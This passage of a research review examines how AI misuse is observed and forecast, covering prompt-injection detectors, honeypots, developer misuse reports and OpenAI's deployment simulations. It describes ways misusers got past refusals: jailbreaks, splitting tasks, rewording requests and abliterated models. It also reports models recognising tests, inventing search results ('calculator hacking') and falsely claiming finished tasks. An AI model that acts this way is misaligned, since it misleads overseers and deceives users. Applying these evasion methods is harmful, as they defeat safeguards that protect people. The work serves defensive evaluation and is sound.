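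This version detected 45.8% of unseen attack sources, and another that used the whole history detected 64.8%. Adding either to an existing guardrail increased the share of successful attacks flagged for stricter handling by 7 to 10 percentage points. But Qian and colleagues built their test streams from attacks alone, with long runs from one source at a time. A deployed system receives attacks from many people at once, scattered among far more harmless prompts.

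Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion web addresses from October 2025, plus two smaller sources, for indirect prompt injections in web pages and confirmed about 15,400. Fifty-four templates accounted for 95% of them. Of the affected pages with an archived copy from a year earlier, 65.8% already contained an injection then.

The method made a finding of slow change more likely. The researchers started from pages that had an injection in October 2025 and looked backwards, so they couldn't see injections that had been removed before then. They also searched for 3,963 known phrases, which would miss a new kind of attack. Many of the injections weren't malicious, since site owners had often written them to protect their content or identify bots.

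Google ran a similar search on several snapshots of the web and found 32% more malicious injections in February 2026 than in November 2025. Most were still simple, and Google saw few of the advanced techniques that researchers had published. Observed attacks were therefore less advanced than elicited ones, at least on the public web, although Google also began with known phrases and its data excluded most social media.

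A detector can fail much more abruptly when the setting changes than when time passes. Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, tested 15 detectors of prompt injection with thresholds that flagged 1% of harmless inputs. One of them, PIGuard, caught 95.1% of injections in BIPIA, a benchmark of emails, tables and code, but only 2.1% in the tool outputs that agents read in AgentDojo. By comparison, the fixed jailbreak detector lost about 5 points over nine months of drift.

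PIGuard's training data included 1,116 full inputs from BIPIA. It also included many attacks from another collection, but only as short prompts. When those attacks appeared inside tool outputs, PIGuard caught them no more often than attacks it had never seen (52.1% against 55.8%). Horizon-Labs, the best detector on both of Liu's agent benchmarks, had no training data in common with either, but it had trained on inputs in an agent's format. It caught 82.2% of the injections in AgentDojo and all of those in the other benchmark.

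Self-training could not have made PIGuard work in AgentDojo, because PIGuard would have labelled nearly every injection as harmless. A developer who moves a detector from a chatbot to an agent therefore needs correctly labelled examples from the agent's tools before letting the detector label its own training data.

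## What decoy services and misuse reports record

Retraining a detector on incoming prompts requires live traffic, which only the company running a service has. Everyone else can look for real attacks by running a honeypot and recording what attackers do to it, or by reading the reports in which AI developers describe misuse they have stopped.

### Bait and realism

A honeypot has no legitimate users, so its owner doesn't have to pick out attacks from millions of innocent conversations. *OllamaDrama* (Elzer, Johansen and Vasilomanolakis, 2026) classifies honeypots by how much of the real service they provide. A low-interaction honeypot returns fixed replies, a medium-interaction one imitates some of the service's functions, and a high-interaction one is a complete working system.

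Who a decoy service attracts depends on the bait. An AI server with no password attracts programs that scan the internet for open machines, and a cloud key left in public code attracts people who collect keys to use or resell. Neither is likely to attract someone who wants help with a poison and already has a chatbot account.

How realistic a decoy is affects how long attackers stay. Zenity Labs' *What You Don’t Know Can Hurt You*, which describes a network of decoy AI systems, warns that researchers learn almost nothing from an obviously fake decoy, while attackers can use an overly permissive one to harm somebody else. Some attackers check for decoys, so the data decoys collect probably over-represent attackers who don't. *Say Shibboleth* (2026) cites a test in which an AI hacking agent recognised open-source decoys 97% of the time when its prompt listed clues to look for, and 19% of the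 time when it didn't.

### A leaked key and 75,000 prompts

In 2024 the security company Permiso noticed that attackers were running AI models on its clients' cloud accounts, at the clients' expense. None of those clients had logged the prompts, so nobody knew what the attackers were using the models for. Permiso's *When AI Gets Hijacked* describes how the company found out. Permiso set up an Amazon cloud account that could run Anthropic's Claude models, turned on prompt logging, and left a working key to the account in a file on GitHub, a site where programmers share code.

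People tried the key within minutes, and attempts from 12 networks continued for six weeks. After about 40 days, one operator's traffic surged, and Permiso recorded more than 75,000 successful requests in two days, almost all for sexual role-play. The operator seemed to be running a chat service on the key, using common jailbreaks to get past Claude's refusals. Amazon blocked it about 35 hours after the surge began. If Permiso had stopped after a month, it would have missed nearly everything it learned about what attackers do with a stolen key.

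In Anthropic's crowdworker red-team attacks, discrimination and hate speech were the most common harm, and sexual content was not among the top five. The honeypot's log is much closer to WildChat, where sexual content made up most of the flagged messages. Because the two records come from such different sources, their similarity is reasonable evidence that red-team data under-represent sexual role-play. The log is poor evidence of how common other kinds of misuse are, because almost all its prompts came through a single operator, and a spammer using the key as heavily might have produced 75,000 requests for spam instead.

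Not all of the operator's customers were misusers either. Permiso's Ian Ahl told Krebs on Security (2024) that much of the chat was harmless sexual role-play, while some involved child sexual abuse or rape. Customers may not have known that the service ran on someone else's account, or that it had added a jailbreak to their messages. A developer who labelled all 75,000 prompts as equally harmful would train a guardrail to treat legal fantasies the same as illegal ones.

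The log also leaves out more careful operators. The most popular program for sharing stolen keys checks whether prompt logging is on and, by default, skips any key with logging on. Permiso recorded some visitors making this check.

### A server with no model behind it

Elzer and colleagues built a honeypot called Ollure, which imitates Ollama, a popular program for running AI models on your own computer. Ollama doesn't require a password by default, and users often leave it open to the internet by mistake. The researchers ran four copies of Ollure for 84 days, from June to September 2026, and recorded 290,887 interactions from 2,793 addresses.

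About 79% of the interactions were only requests for the server's list of models or its software version. Another 1.4% were attempts to download, create, upload or delete models. The remaining 19% were requests for model output, and nearly all of these contained prompts, which the researchers sorted by type.

| Type of prompt | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 31,703 | 56.8% |
| Repeating or reversing text | 7,223 | 12.9% |
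| Questions about the model or its system | 4,148 | 7.4% |
| Greetings | 2,988 | 5.4% |
| General knowledge and creative writing | 2,008 | 3.6% |
| Toxic requests, such as how to make illegal drugs | 19 | 0.03% |
| Everything else | 7,730 | 13.8% |

About 1 prompt in 2,900 was toxic, and the 19 toxic prompts contained nine different texts. Elzer and colleagues think the simple questions were automated checks of whether a model was answering and which model it was. Other decoys received similar traffic. ThaiCERT's *Over 91,000 AI Attack Attempts Detected, Targeting Ollama and OpenAI-Related Systems* describes a campaign that sent basic questions to dozens of AI services to build a list of targets.

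Ollure recorded real attacks, but many targeted the server rather than seeking harmful answers. Some visitors tried to read password files, steal cloud credentials or mine cryptocurrency. In another 27 requests, visitors tried to plant a message asking for Bitcoin. Attacks on the model included prompt injections, some using role-play or a switch of language, to extract its hidden instructions or details of the system. The researchers don't count these separately, and many of the 4,148 questions in the same category only asked what the model was.

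Visitors also made 501 requests to download "abliterated" models, whose weights have been altered so that the models no longer refuse and users don't need a jailbreak.

Ollure has no real model behind it, so the 19 toxic prompts are weak evidence of what people would do with a working model. The more advanced version can do simple sums and repeat words, which is enough to pass an automated check. But anyone who then asks for something useful gets a canned reply and has no reason to continue, so the log tends to end just before misuse would begin.

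Even the number of interactions depends on how the decoy behaves. The two simpler copies, which gave only fixed replies, recorded 203,303 interactions, while the two more realistic ones recorded 87,584. About the same number of addresses contacted each pair. One address sent 63,690 requests to a single simple copy, more than a fifth of the total, but the median address sent only two or three requests to any one copy. Weighting attacks by the number of requests would therefore mostly measure a few programs stuck in a loop.

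Elzer and colleagues suggest adding a small real model in future. Permiso's experiment shows the drawbacks of that approach. According to Krebs on Security, the experiment cost Permiso about $3,500, and the model produced some of the material that guardrails are meant to stop.

### Counting rare attackers

Honeypots can also show that a new kind of attacker exists. *LLM Agent Honeypot* (Reworr, 2024) describes a decoy that the research group Palisade built to find AI agents hacking on their own. It looked like an ordinary, badly protected server, but its replies contained hidden instructions that an AI agent might follow and a conventional attack program would ignore. The researchers also measured response times to distinguish agents from people, who type more slowly. In about three months they recorded 8,130,731 attempts and eight possible AI agents.

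That is roughly one in a million. Given sampling error, the true rate of detectable agents could be between about 0.4 and 1.9 per million. The bigger problem is that an agent that ignored the instructions would look like any other program. The result is also from 2024, and AI agents have since become much better at hacking.

Zenity's decoys, which ran in 2026 and included AI gateways and agents, recorded more varied activity. Zenity Labs saw attackers connect ready-made hacking agents to AI servers they had hijacked, in one case to attack a live website. Ollure, which had no model for an agent to use, recorded nothing of this kind. 01net's *New research exposes how threat actors are hijacking AI infrastructure* reports hundreds of attack attempts over six weeks and thousands across all the decoys. These counts can't be compared with Palisade's rate without the total number of interactions.

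### How developers find and choose cases

AI developers can see misuse that never reaches a honeypot, and they publish reports on some of it. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026, including hacking, propaganda, weapons software and fraud.

Anthropic's own monitoring found many of the cases. A tip from investigators who track the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary organisation, exposed a propaganda operation in the Central African Republic. One biology case began when a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application for research that could make a virus more dangerous. *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes how an OpenAI investigation into AI-generated social media posts uncovered a fake think tank. An operation that triggers no detector and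 attracts no outside attention is unlikely to appear in any report.

Developers then choose which cases to publish. Anthropic says its cases "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel ones it has found. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) counts just over 40 networks that the company stopped and reported in 20 months, which can only be a small part of the misuse on such a large service. According to Anthropic, Google published a tracker in 2026 that covers one kind of abuse, copying a model's abilities by training another model on its answers.

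*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analyses a larger sample, 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious hacking activity between March 2025 and March 2026. This sample is also selective, because the researchers included only accounts with enough detail to classify the techniques.

### What misusers wanted, and whether they needed a jailbreak

Most red-teamers try to get one harmful answer, but the people in these reports were usually trying to get a job done, and much of what they asked for was ordinary office work or programming. One Russian influence operation used ChatGPT mainly to write internal reports to a superior, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). In most cases OpenAI didn't see the operators use its models to write the propaganda. Bloomberg Government's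 *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026) describes a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT for help planning a campaign against Japan's prime minister, which it refused to give. The user also asked it to edit status reports on covert operations.

Guru and colleagues found that 67% of the hacking accounts had used Claude to develop malware, while only 6.5% had used it to move between machines inside a victim's network. Anthropic's crowdworkers, by contrast, hadn't asked for malicious code. The comparison is uneven because Guru and colleagues looked only at hackers, but it shows that a red-team dataset can completely miss a common use.

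None of these reports counts how many operations needed a jailbreak. Anthropic's cases suggest that other ways of getting help are at least as important.

| Operation | Response to its requests | How the work continued |
|---|---|---|
| Iranian malware developer | Claude refused nine of ten openly malicious requests | The developer split the project into harmless-looking web tasks |
| Network of fake dating apps | Almost no refusals in the conversations Anthropic sampled | The instructions looked like ordinary role-play |
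| Chinese police surveillance | Claude refused to write a report on suppressing unrest | The user asked again in a different way |
| Election manipulation in Malaysia | Claude refused several requests | The operators negotiated milder wording |
| Purchasing for Russian defence customers | No refusals reported | Each request looked like routine business |
| Platform for virus researchers | A classifier blocked some requests | The platform sent such requests to other companies' models |

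Of these, asking again in different words is the closest to a jailbreak. The dating network is an extreme case of misuse that didn't need a jailbreak. Its 4,700 invented personas talked to at least 25,000 people in two weeks, and no single conversation showed that the service was advertising the personas as human.

A log of one kind of misuse would look much like a red-team dataset, because a real attacker was actively probing the model. An AI lab that wanted to copy Claude's reasoning sent more than 12,000 requests, each using a different technique to extract it. Most failed, but the lab then used the successful techniques in a larger campaign.

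The cases still can't show what share of misuse involves jailbreaks, because whether a guardrail recognises a jailbreak affects whether investigators notice its user.

### Why selected cases cannot give rates

Suppose that N_i is the number of operations of type i, d_i the chance that the developer detects one, and s_i the chance that it publishes a case once it has detected it. The expected share of that type among published cases is then approximately

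N_i × d_i × s_i / Σ (N_j × d_j × s_j),

where the sum runs over all types. In an invented example, a service has 10,000 scams and 10 weapons projects. The developer detects 20% of the scams and publishes 1 in 1,000 of those, so two scams reach the report. It detects half the weapons projects and publishes 80% of those, so four reach the report. Weapons projects outnumber scams two to one in the report, although scams are 1,000 times as common on the service.

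A developer could correct for selection in its misuse reports if it knew the probability of detecting each operation and the probability of publishing each detected case, just as it can reweight an active-learning sample. It could record how it chose cases for publication, but it has no direct way to know how many operations it failed to detect.

Differences between companies' reports illustrate the problem. Anthropic's September 2026 report has five cases about biology and one about scams. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) lists seven named operations, including two scams and four influence operations, but none about biology. These differences don't establish that people who misuse AI for biology prefer Claude or that scammers prefer ChatGPT.

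Trends are also hard to interpret. Guru and colleagues scored accounts by risk and found that the share rated medium or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year they studied to 56% in the second. They acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise.

Anthropic came closer to measuring a rate of misuse when it searched 30 days of activity linked to state institutions that it considers adversarial. It found about 35 research efforts, most ordinary civilian science. The search also recorded harmless work because it started from a defined group instead of known misuse. The result still applies only to activity that Anthropic could link to those institutions, some of which were hiding their location.

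### Training a guardrail on these records

Elzer and colleagues have released Ollure's data, but it contains only nine different toxic prompts for training a guardrail to recognise misuse. The data would be more useful for a detector that looks at sequences of requests and warns an owner that a stranger is testing the server.

Permiso's log contains far more actual misuse. Permiso gave the log to Anthropic and reports that Anthropic already knew about the jailbreaks and was working on fixes. Zenity's *Proof Over Prediction* says the company builds detection rules directly from what its decoys record, although writing a rule for a known attack is different from training a guardrail.

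Anthropic has done the most, at least publicly, to use misuse cases to improve safeguards. It says it is using failures from the Chinese police cases to develop new safeguards and train its models, and Guru and colleagues report that it updated its classifiers after their analysis. Neither report measured how much this helped. No published study appears to have trained a guardrail on honeypot logs or records of investigated misuse and then tested it on later attacks.

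Such a study might find only a small benefit for guardrails that judge one message at a time. By Bayes' rule,

odds of misuse after seeing a message = odds before × likelihood ratio,

where the likelihood ratio is how much more often misusers send that message than other people do. A request for a price quote from a parts supplier might have a ratio close to 1. Labelling thousands of such requests as misuse would not help a guardrail tell them apart, and would probably make it block honest buyers.

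But weak signs of misuse can add up over an account's history. If 1 account in 1,000 belongs to a misuser, and an account shows ten independent signs that are each twice as common among misusers, the chance that it belongs to a misuser rises from 0.1% to about 51%. Real signs overlap, so the true figure would be lower, but this accumulation explains why investigators can recognise an operation that a guardrail missed by checking one message at a time.

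Anthropic similarly argues that, in biology, developers need both classifiers and information about accounts and institutions, so they must keep records of what users do. The platform for virus researchers accessed Claude partly through a service that retained no data, so investigators had much less history to examine.

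## Predicting failures from ordinary and from difficult prompts

Misuse reports describe past harm, but developers have to decide whether a new model is safe enough before releasing it. They usually base that decision on difficult prompts, such as red-team attacks and conversations in which earlier models failed. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) tested how well one set of difficult prompts predicts failures in use. They worked at OpenAI, so they could check each forecast against what happened on ChatGPT after release.

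### Replaying old conversations with a new model

The researchers compared the difficult prompts with a method they call deployment simulation, which reuses ordinary conversations with the previous model. It has five steps:

1. The researchers draw users' messages at random from recent traffic. They keep each conversation up to the chosen message and delete everything after it.
2. The new model writes the next answer.
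3. An automated audit searches the answers for kinds of failure that nobody has listed yet.
4. A grading model checks each answer for every known kind of failure. The share of answers with a given failure is the forecast for that failure.
5. After release, the same grading model checks a sample of the new model's real answers, and the researchers compare the two rates.

The forecast will be right if users have the same mix of conversations with the new model as with the old one, and if the simulated setting works like the real one.

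Williams and colleagues tracked 20 kinds of failure. Eleven concern disallowed content, such as hate, extremism and help with violent crime, and nine concern misconduct by the model itself, such as inventing search results. Only the first group has much to do with misuse, and even in that group the researchers counted harmful answers without checking whether the user wanted one.

The data came from about 1.3 million conversations with four GPT-5-series models between August 2025 and March 2026. The researchers used only conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They excluded ChatGPT's Temporary Chats, conversations with file attachments, and all traffic from employees, ChatGPT Enterprise customers, the coding agent Codex, and outside software that calls the models directly. Someone who wants to hide misuse could easily choose a Temporary Chat or refuse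 to share data, and large operations tend to use software to call the models. The remaining traffic therefore probably contains less deliberate misuse than OpenAI's services as a whole.

### Prompts chosen because models failed on them

The alternative method, Challenging Prompts, also uses real conversations, but OpenAI selected them because earlier models had handled them badly. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) says the company uses the results in launch decisions. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety report on a later model, warns that error rates on these prompts don't represent those in average traffic.

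Comparing the two methods nearly isolates the effect of selection, because both sets of prompts came from ChatGPT's users and nobody had asked them to attack anything.

Selecting past failures can mislead even if every prompt is real. A new model's failure rate has two parts:

P(new fails) = P(old fails) × P(new fails | old fails) + P(old succeeds) × P(new fails | old succeeds).

Testing a new model on prompts where an old model failed measures only P(new fails | old fails). Suppose that two models each fail on 1 prompt in 1,000, and that half of the new model's failures are on prompts where the old one also failed. On the selected prompts, the old model fails every time and the new one half the time, so the new model looks twice as safe even though both have the same overall failure rate. OpenAI mentions a bias of this kind in the GPT-6 Astra card. Two earlier models refused less often on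 a fixed set of jailbreaks, which OpenAI expected because attacker models had written those jailbreaks to beat past GPT models.

The comparison is imperfect because Challenging Prompts is also much smaller than the simulations, which used hundreds of thousands of conversations. The scores in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) suggest that Challenging Prompts has only about 53 prompts on extremism and 65 on gore, since every published score in those categories fits a set of that size. In a small set, a few odd prompts can change the result. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports a drop in the score for hate, which OpenAI traced to requests to translate hateful text. OpenAI's policies allow such translations.

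### How the forecasts turned out

The main test was GPT-5.4. To turn a Challenging Prompts score into a forecast, Williams and colleagues fitted the equation

log q = α log x + β

separately for each category, where x is the share of Challenging Prompts on which a model failed and q is its failure rate in use. They had only three earlier models from which to estimate α and β, so the fit was bound to be fragile. The table shows both forecasts for the nine categories that Challenging Prompts covers. The last three columns are failures per 100,000 answers.

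| Disallowed content | Share of Challenging Prompts failed | Forecast from Challenging Prompts | Forecast from simulation | Actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 6.7% | 53.9 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Harassment | 21.0% | 47.6 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Hate | 5.7% | 18.6 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Help with violent crime | 2.9% | 23.7 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Graphic violence | 16.9% | 12.1 | 11.5 | 13.7 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 3.4% | 6.6 | 7.9 | 12.3 |
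| Help with non-violent crime | 0.0% | 0.7 | 12.0 | 11.4 |
| Extremism | 0.0% | 0.1 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| Self-harm | 1.3% | 4.5 | 5.5 | 3.7 |

The raw scores are a poor guide to which failures are common. GPT-5.4 failed on 16.9% of the prompts about graphic violence and 6.7% of the sexual ones, but in real use it produced disallowed sexual content eight times as often as disallowed violence. It failed on none of the prompts about non-violent crime, yet about 1 in 8,800 of its answers in real use gave disallowed help with such crimes. This is an example of the problem Kaur described, that a clean result on one distribution puts no upper limit on failures in another.

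Simulation was closer in six of the nine categories, and where it lost, the gap was small except for harassment. To test whether this could be luck, the researchers scored each forecast by

−[K log p + (N − K) log(1 − p)] / N,

where p is the forecast rate and K is the number of failures among N real answers. A lower score means that the forecast made the actual count less surprising. They then took the nine differences in score and reversed their signs in every possible combination. Of the 512 combinations, 24 favoured simulation at least as much as the real results did, which gives a p-value of 0.0469.

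That figure is weaker evidence than it looks. Williams and colleagues registered their first forecasts before GPT-5.4's release, and those forecasts gave a p-value of 0.13 on the same test. After the release, but before looking at the outcomes, they improved the simulation, and the p-value fell to 0.006. After seeing the outcomes, they found and corrected a mistake that had put Challenging Prompts at a disadvantage, and the p-value rose to 0.0469. They say the final result should not count as confirmatory.

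Simulation also better predicted whether a failure would become more or less common. Across three releases, 13 of the 27 changes in these categories were at least 1.5-fold. Simulation correctly predicted the direction of 12 of these 13 (92%), and Challenging Prompts seven (54%). Three of the six misses by Challenging Prompts were on extremism, where the models failed on none of its prompts, so the set couldn't show any change. Without extremism, simulation was right on nine of ten changes and Challenging Prompts on seven. Part of simulation's advantage therefore comes from having enough prompts, or hard enough ones, to produce any failures. On the 14 smaller changes, simulation was right eight times and Challenging Prompts nine.

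Neither method did better overall than assuming that the rates would stay the same. Simulation predicted GPT-5.4's rates better than GPT-5.2's actual rates did in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse. It did better in eight of the 11 categories where the rate changed at least 1.5-fold and in three of the other nine. Developers most want to know about large changes, but they don't know in advance which categories will have them.

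On the nine shared categories, assuming no change would have beaten Challenging Prompts by almost as much as simulation did, according to the published scores. Most of simulation's advantage in estimating rates therefore reflects how badly the difficult prompts did.

### Where the errors came from

The largest error concerned calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as though it had run a search. The forecast from simulation was 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. GPT-5.2's rate had been 11.0, so a forecast of no change would have been much closer.

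Williams and colleagues separated two possible causes of such errors. First, they replayed GPT-5.4's conversations through the same model and compared the failure rates with the real ones. Since the model and conversations were the same, any large difference had to come from the simulated setting. They then compared that replay with GPT-5.4's answers to GPT-5.2's conversations to measure the effect of changes in what users sent. The simulated setting caused most of the largest errors, and they suspect the main fault was software that differed from the live service. With a perfect simulation, the largest remaining error would have been about 2.5-fold.

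This is encouraging for anyone who relies on observed data, because one model's traffic was a fairly good stand-in for the next model's, at least over a few months and for common failures. Failure rates typically varied more while a single model was in use than from one model to the next, so the researchers think sampling only the most recent weeks might have been better.

OpenAI has since applied both methods to GPT-5.6, and they pointed to problems in different categories. On Challenging Prompts, the share of safe answers about gore fell from 80.0% for GPT-5.5 to 70.8% for the largest GPT-5.6 model, while the share for sexual content hardly changed. Simulation predicted a 40% rise in disallowed sexual content, from 0.05% to 0.07% of answers. If the set has 65 prompts, the gore result could well be chance, because the drop would amount to 19 failures instead of 13. The predicted rise in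 sexual content could also be chance, because OpenAI used a lenient threshold that about one in ten unchanged categories would pass.

OpenAI published the GPT-5.6 card with the model, so the card contains no post-release rates that could settle the question. OpenAI also couldn't fairly check its GPT-5.5 forecasts, because it had changed the simulation too much in the meantime. GPT-5.4 appears to be the only release with a published check of forecasts that researchers fixed before seeing the outcomes.

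### When a model recognises a test

Difficult prompts may also mislead because a model can tell it is being tested and behave better than usual. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 records of its own work and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. It labelled at least 98.9% of records from standard tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones. The clues were mostly obvious, such as exam-style questions.

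In its private reasoning, GPT-5.2 considered how someone would grade or monitor it in 62% to 76% of the samples from two groups of alignment tests, which check whether a model deceives or cheats. In real conversations, it did so 0.12% of the time.

This problem could affect red-team prompts written to a recognisable formula, such as AdvBench's, but it probably doesn't explain the poor forecasts from Challenging Prompts. Those prompts came from real conversations, so they should look realistic.

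Newer models may suspect a test even when the prompts are realistic. In September 2026, OpenAI replayed 54,218 tasks that its employees had given Codex. GPT-6 Astra's reasoning mentioned the possibility of a test in 9.6% of them, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 and 0.76% in the original traffic, which came from several models. An agent's tools have to respond to whatever it does, so OpenAI had another model imitate them, and errors in the imitation may have made some models suspicious. One commenter on *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, a forum post about the earlier study of the same name, wrote that tool errors and unexpectedly edited files also cause such suspicions in real use.

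GPT-6 Astra received 34 flags for serious misconduct in the replay, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6. Excluding tasks where either model had mentioned a test made little difference to the gap, but a model can suspect a test without mentioning it. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed even more signs of recognising tests.

### A public log in place of private traffic

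Outside researchers can't replay OpenAI's traffic. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) tests whether they can predict failures by replaying public conversations from WildChat instead. Sheahan and Carroll randomly sampled about 100,000 of these conversations, had five OpenAI models write new final answers, and compared the rates of 19 kinds of failure in those answers with the rates on ChatGPT.

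The WildChat forecasts had a correlation of 0.65 with real rates, and 95% of them were within about a factor of 11. Because the rates ranged over a factor of about 10,000, forecasts this rough could still separate common failures from very rare ones, but they could not reliably show which of two similar rates was higher. In the related analysis by Williams and colleagues, which covered three of the models, the average error was 2.44-fold with WildChat and 1.75-fold with recent private traffic. Forecasts from WildChat identified the better of two models 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

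Conversations from 2023 and 2024 worked better than one might expect, given that about 67% of those sampled had no more than two user messages and 3% consisted of a single greeting. WildChat still led GPT-5.1 to produce calculator hacking at a rate similar to that in real use, although that failure didn't exist when people wrote the prompts. Old prompts can evidently reveal a new failure if it arises in ordinary tasks.

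The method did much worse on six kinds of failure that Sheahan and Carroll associate with agents, such as lying about tools or falsely claiming to have finished a task. They report errors about 37 times as large as for the other categories, but the exact multiple deserves little weight. The same post gives an average error of 3.6-fold for eight kinds of misconduct, including all six of these, and the two figures can only both be right if they are different kinds of average. In a separate statistical test, the agent-related forecasts were also worse, which makes sense because WildChat contains almost no work by agents.

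A forecast of misuse based on WildChat could also depend mostly on how the new model handles seven old jailbreaks. These are the most common jailbreaks in the log and make up nearly 1% of it, so a random sample of 100,000 conversations would contain almost 1,000 copies of them. If the model responded to a tenth of those copies with forbidden sexual content, that alone would add about 100 failures per 100,000 answers, nearly as many as GPT-5.4 produced from all causes on ChatGPT.

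### Close agreement with a synthetic audit

Sheahan and Carroll also compared WildChat with Petri, an auditing tool from Anthropic. In Petri, a language model holds long, invented conversations with the model under test to try to elicit serious misconduct, such as deception or help with misuse. Petri's data are entirely elicited, since no real user writes any of the prompts.

The researchers had 15 models from four companies answer 10,000 WildChat prompts. GPT-5.4, which was given no list of categories, then judged whether each answer contained anything it considered misaligned. Eleven of the models also had published Petri scores. For these models, the WildChat and Petri rankings had a correlation of 0.973, where 1 means an identical order, and put 53 of the 55 pairs of models in the same order.

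Sheahan and Carroll offer two explanations for the agreement between the two methods and don't choose between them. One is that a model's behaviour in ordinary conversations reflects a general tendency that also governs its behaviour when the stakes are high. The other, which they call more cautious, is that Petri's overall score depends largely on common faults, such as complying too readily or making things up. In that case, both methods measure general quality, and their agreement provides little information about rare, serious failures.

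The two rankings may also agree for a simpler reason: both measures show models improving over time, and any two measures that favour newer models will rank a set of old and new models in much the same order. A fairer test would compare models released at about the same time. The researchers also had to guess the names of some models in the Petri chart from their release dates, and they acknowledge that an OpenAI judge might favour OpenAI's models. A different judge, also from OpenAI, produced nearly the same order.

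The agreement is still a reason not to dismiss elicited data altogether. But a synthetic test can rank models correctly without showing how often any of them fails. Ranking 11 models on one overall score is also much easier than detecting changes in a single kind of failure from one release to the next, as Challenging Prompts had to do.

### What ordinary traffic leaves out about misuse

Most people in a random sample of ChatGPT traffic aren't attacking anything, so a forecast for the whole sample reveals little about attackers. Leaving aside harmful answers to innocent questions,

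rate of harmful answers = share of messages that seek harm × attack success rate.

A rate of 10 per 100,000 could mean that users sought harm in 10,000 messages and succeeded in 0.1% of them, or that they sought it in 20 and succeeded in half. The model resists misuse far better in the first case. A developer could tell which case applies by grading the users' messages as well as the answers, but Williams and colleagues report grades only for the answers.

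Simulation also forecasts only how the new model would handle attacks written for the old one. The replay stops after one new answer, so attackers can't reword a refused request or look for weaknesses in the new model. In early experiments, Williams and colleagues found no meaningful benefit from simulating more turns, but that was for all traffic, in which persistent attackers are a tiny minority.

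The most serious attacks are also too rare to show up. OpenAI says its method can't be expected to measure anything that happens less than once in 200,000 messages. If a catastrophic failure happens once in 10 million conversations, a simulation of a million has less than a 10% chance of including one. The automated audit has a similar limit. The researchers assume it will detect a new kind of failure when there are ten examples. To be nearly certain of having ten in GPT-5.4's 700,000 conversations, the failure must appear about 20 times on average. The audit also searched only for new misconduct by the model, not for new kinds of misuse.

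Williams and colleagues suggest oversampling the conversations most likely to go wrong, then weighting the results to correct for the oversampling, as a developer can with an active-learning sample. This would make rare failures easier to measure, but it can't help with failures that involve a new ability no earlier conversation used.

The study didn't train a defence, so it doesn't show what a guardrail would learn from either set of prompts. OpenAI picked the difficult prompts because models had failed on them, which makes them a poor basis for forecasting failures but may make them much better training examples than ordinary traffic.

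The researchers argue that difficult prompts remain crucial for learning what a model does in situations that almost never arise in ordinary use, so they don't propose to replace stress tests. OpenAI likewise describes simulation as a complement to red-teaming. The argument is convincing for severe misuse, where even one working attack matters. OpenAI's work on GPT-5.6 was consistent with this view, since it included more than 700,000 GPU hours of automated search for universal jailbreaks.
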